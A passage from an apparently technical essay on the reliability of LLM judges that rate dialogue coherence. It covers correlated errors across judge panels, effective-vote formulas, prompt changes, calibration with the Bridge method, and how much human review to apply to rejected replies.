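so the panel's false rejection rate is 21.6%. If the judges all err on the same replies, the rate stays at 30%. In an intermediate case, they might share a single verdict on 39% of replies and decide independently on the rest. The correlation between their errors would then be 0.39, and the panel would wrongly reject about 25% of good replies.

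Three runs of the same judge tend to repeat the same errors. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026), a judge of whether AI agents had completed their tasks agreed with itself 98.2% of the time but with the benchmark's own scoring only 56.2%. Repeated runs can average out random variation in a judge's output, but not a consistent bias.

A standard formula expresses a panel's size as an effective number of independent votes:

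k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ),

where k is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. Three judges with a correlation of 0.39 provide about 1.7 effective votes. However many judges join, the number can't exceed 1/ρ, which is about 2.6 here.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* found that its nine judges provided 2.18 effective votes on the main test, where they judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The panel was right on 72.0% of items and the best single judge on 71.8%, while independent judges with the same error rates would have reached about 94%. On two other datasets, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to shared errors.

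Panels sometimes do better than this. *SynthAVE* (2026) used judges to check product information for online shops. Its panel of 21 combinations of model and prompt provided only about 2.6 effective votes, but it still outperformed each of its members. The average error correlation was 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families, so adding a judge from a new family helped more than adding another prompt for a model already on the panel.

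Choosing judges from different families may not help much, however. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the probability that two judges are both wrong as

e₁e₂ + ρ√(e₁(1 − e₁)e₂(1 − e₂)),

where e₁ and e₂ are their error rates. With two judges that each wrongly reject 30% of good replies, lowering the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces the share that both reject from 16.6% to 14.5%. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 but using judges with 20% error rates reduces it to 9.8%. In this example, finding more accurate judges helps much more than finding more varied ones.

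Gorbett and colleagues found the same pattern when they tested 15 open models on true and false statements. They used probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal activity. With one type of probe, pairing models from different families lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false statements that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, that share rose slightly even though the correlation fell.

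More capable models may also share more of their errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance, and this agreement was more frequent among more accurate models. The measure doesn't transfer directly to coherence verdicts, because two judges that are both wrong on a yes-or-no question must have given the same answer. For these verdicts, the effective number of votes depends on how often the judges are wrong about the same replies.

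These correlations come from exam questions, statements and product data, so for a dialogue panel, the correlation between judges needs to be measured on dialogue. If the voting rule requires every judge to reject a reply, the panel will make fewer false rejections than its individual judges, but it will also accept more incoherent replies.

Researchers can detect some errors without human labels. Gorbett and colleagues asked models about pairs of opposite statements, such as that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is greater than 72. A model that accepts both must be wrong about one. A researcher could similarly ask a judge, in separate calls, whether a reply is coherent and whether it is incoherent. But this check would miss the error if the judge took a joke literally and answered both questions consistently.

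### Changes to the prompt

Telling the judge that both speakers are human is easy, but no published study appears to have tested whether it reduces false rejections. *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* (2026) shows that a judge can give human habits high scores when its criteria call for them. GPT-5 Mini scored 998 real messages to chatbots and a model's imitation of each on brevity, informality and how the user paced the information. The real messages averaged 4.07 out of 5 and the imitations 2.94.

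Those criteria favoured human messages by design, so the result doesn't show that a judge would rate casual replies as more coherent if told that a person wrote them. Samanta and colleagues' judges strongly preferred the longest chats despite an instruction to ignore length, so adding a sentence about the speakers to the prompt might not change the ratings much either.

A researcher could test the label's effect by presenting the same replies as a human's, an assistant's and "Speaker B's", then comparing the judge's false rejections and false acceptances under each label. When comparing a person with a model, the researcher should describe both the same way, even if this means calling the model human. Otherwise, the label could create a difference in their scores.

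Scoring coherence separately from helpfulness makes the verdict easier to interpret. *Dialogue-SWEBench* (King and Flanigan, 2026), a test of coding agents, combines the two by defining coherence partly as staying on task and steering the conversation towards a solution. Its judge agreed with human raters less on coherence (weighted kappa 0.51) than on naturalness (0.70). This is only weak evidence against combined criteria, because the human raters used the same scale as the judge, and King and Flanigan attribute the lower agreement partly to the difficulty of judging the logic of a whole dialogue.

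Asking a judge about each quality separately may not keep its judgments independent, as Hu and colleagues' tests showed. To check for this, a researcher can take replies that raters consider equally coherent and see whether the judge gives the unhelpful ones lower coherence scores.

Another option is to include human replies as examples in the prompt, but the available evidence isn't encouraging. Zhao and colleagues' prompted judges had five such examples and still rejected many good human replies. The judges weren't also tested without examples, so we can't tell whether the examples helped. A better set would include unhelpful human replies that raters accept and, as with training data, some incoherent human replies. None of these examples should appear in the test.

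Any of these changes could help one judge and harm another. In *LLM-as-a-Judge for Voice-Agent Evaluation*, Singh, Purwar and Srivastava (2026) had GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 grade telecom and retail conversations under three configurations. The judges' reliability depended on both the configuration and which quality they were grading. A researcher who changes the prompt therefore has to measure the false rejection rate again, and the old values of se and sp no longer apply.

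### Calibration and human review

Calibration uses a small set of human labels to adjust a judge's individual verdicts, without retraining it on human replies. Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, propose a method called Bridge. For a yes-or-no judge, their model amounts to

P(raters accept) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a + bz + cx))),

where z is the natural logarithm of P(Yes)/P(No) from the judge, and x is a feature of the reply, such as its length. The human labels determine a, b and c.

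Suppose a judge gives a short joke a 30% probability of being coherent, so z is −0.85. Let x be 1 for short replies and 0 for others, and suppose the labels give a = 1, b = 1 and c = 0.8. The sum a + bz + cx is then 0.95, which makes the adjusted probability 72%. The joke now passes a 50% cut-off because the adjustment corrects for the judge's general strictness (a) and its extra strictness with short replies (c).

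Bridge brought verdicts closer to human ratings in tests with six judges and two benchmarks, even when it didn't use features such as length. The benchmarks contained answers written by models, so the method still needs to be tested on human conversation. It also can't separate replies that have the same features and the same probability from the judge. If a judge gives a short, good joke and a short piece of nonsense the same probability, any adjustment based on probability and length that accepts the joke will also accept the nonsense.

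Sending rejections to a person is the most direct remedy. For 1,000 replies by each of the two speakers in the earlier example, a reviewer would face these numbers:

| | Person | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Coherent replies that the judge rejects | 360 | 45 |
| Incoherent replies that the judge rejects | 95 | 50 |
| Total to review | 455 | 95 |
| Incoherent replies that the judge accepts | 5 | 50 |
| Share accepted after review | 90.5% | 95.0% |

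Even if a reviewer made no mistakes and removed every false rejection, the model would still score higher, because nobody would have checked the 50 incoherent replies that the judge accepted. A fair comparison also needs a review of some accepted replies and an estimate of how many similar errors remain.

Reviewing 455 of 1,000 replies also saves little labour. Trust-or-Escalate, a method that *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* describes, passes a case to a person when the judge's confidence is low. This would reduce the work but miss confident false rejections. Rao and Callison-Burch found that different judges often make the same confident errors, so a second judge may not catch them either.

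The right amount of human review depends on how the judge is used. Someone filtering a large collection of human conversations could review a random sample of the rejected ones, estimate how many good ones the filter removes, and turn it off if it removes too many. An employer grading staff has a stronger reason to review every rejection, because even a rare error affects a particular person. Reviewers should decide before seeing the judge's explanation. Otherwise, they could adopt its objections, as the SODA-EVAL annotators may have done, and confirm a false rejection.
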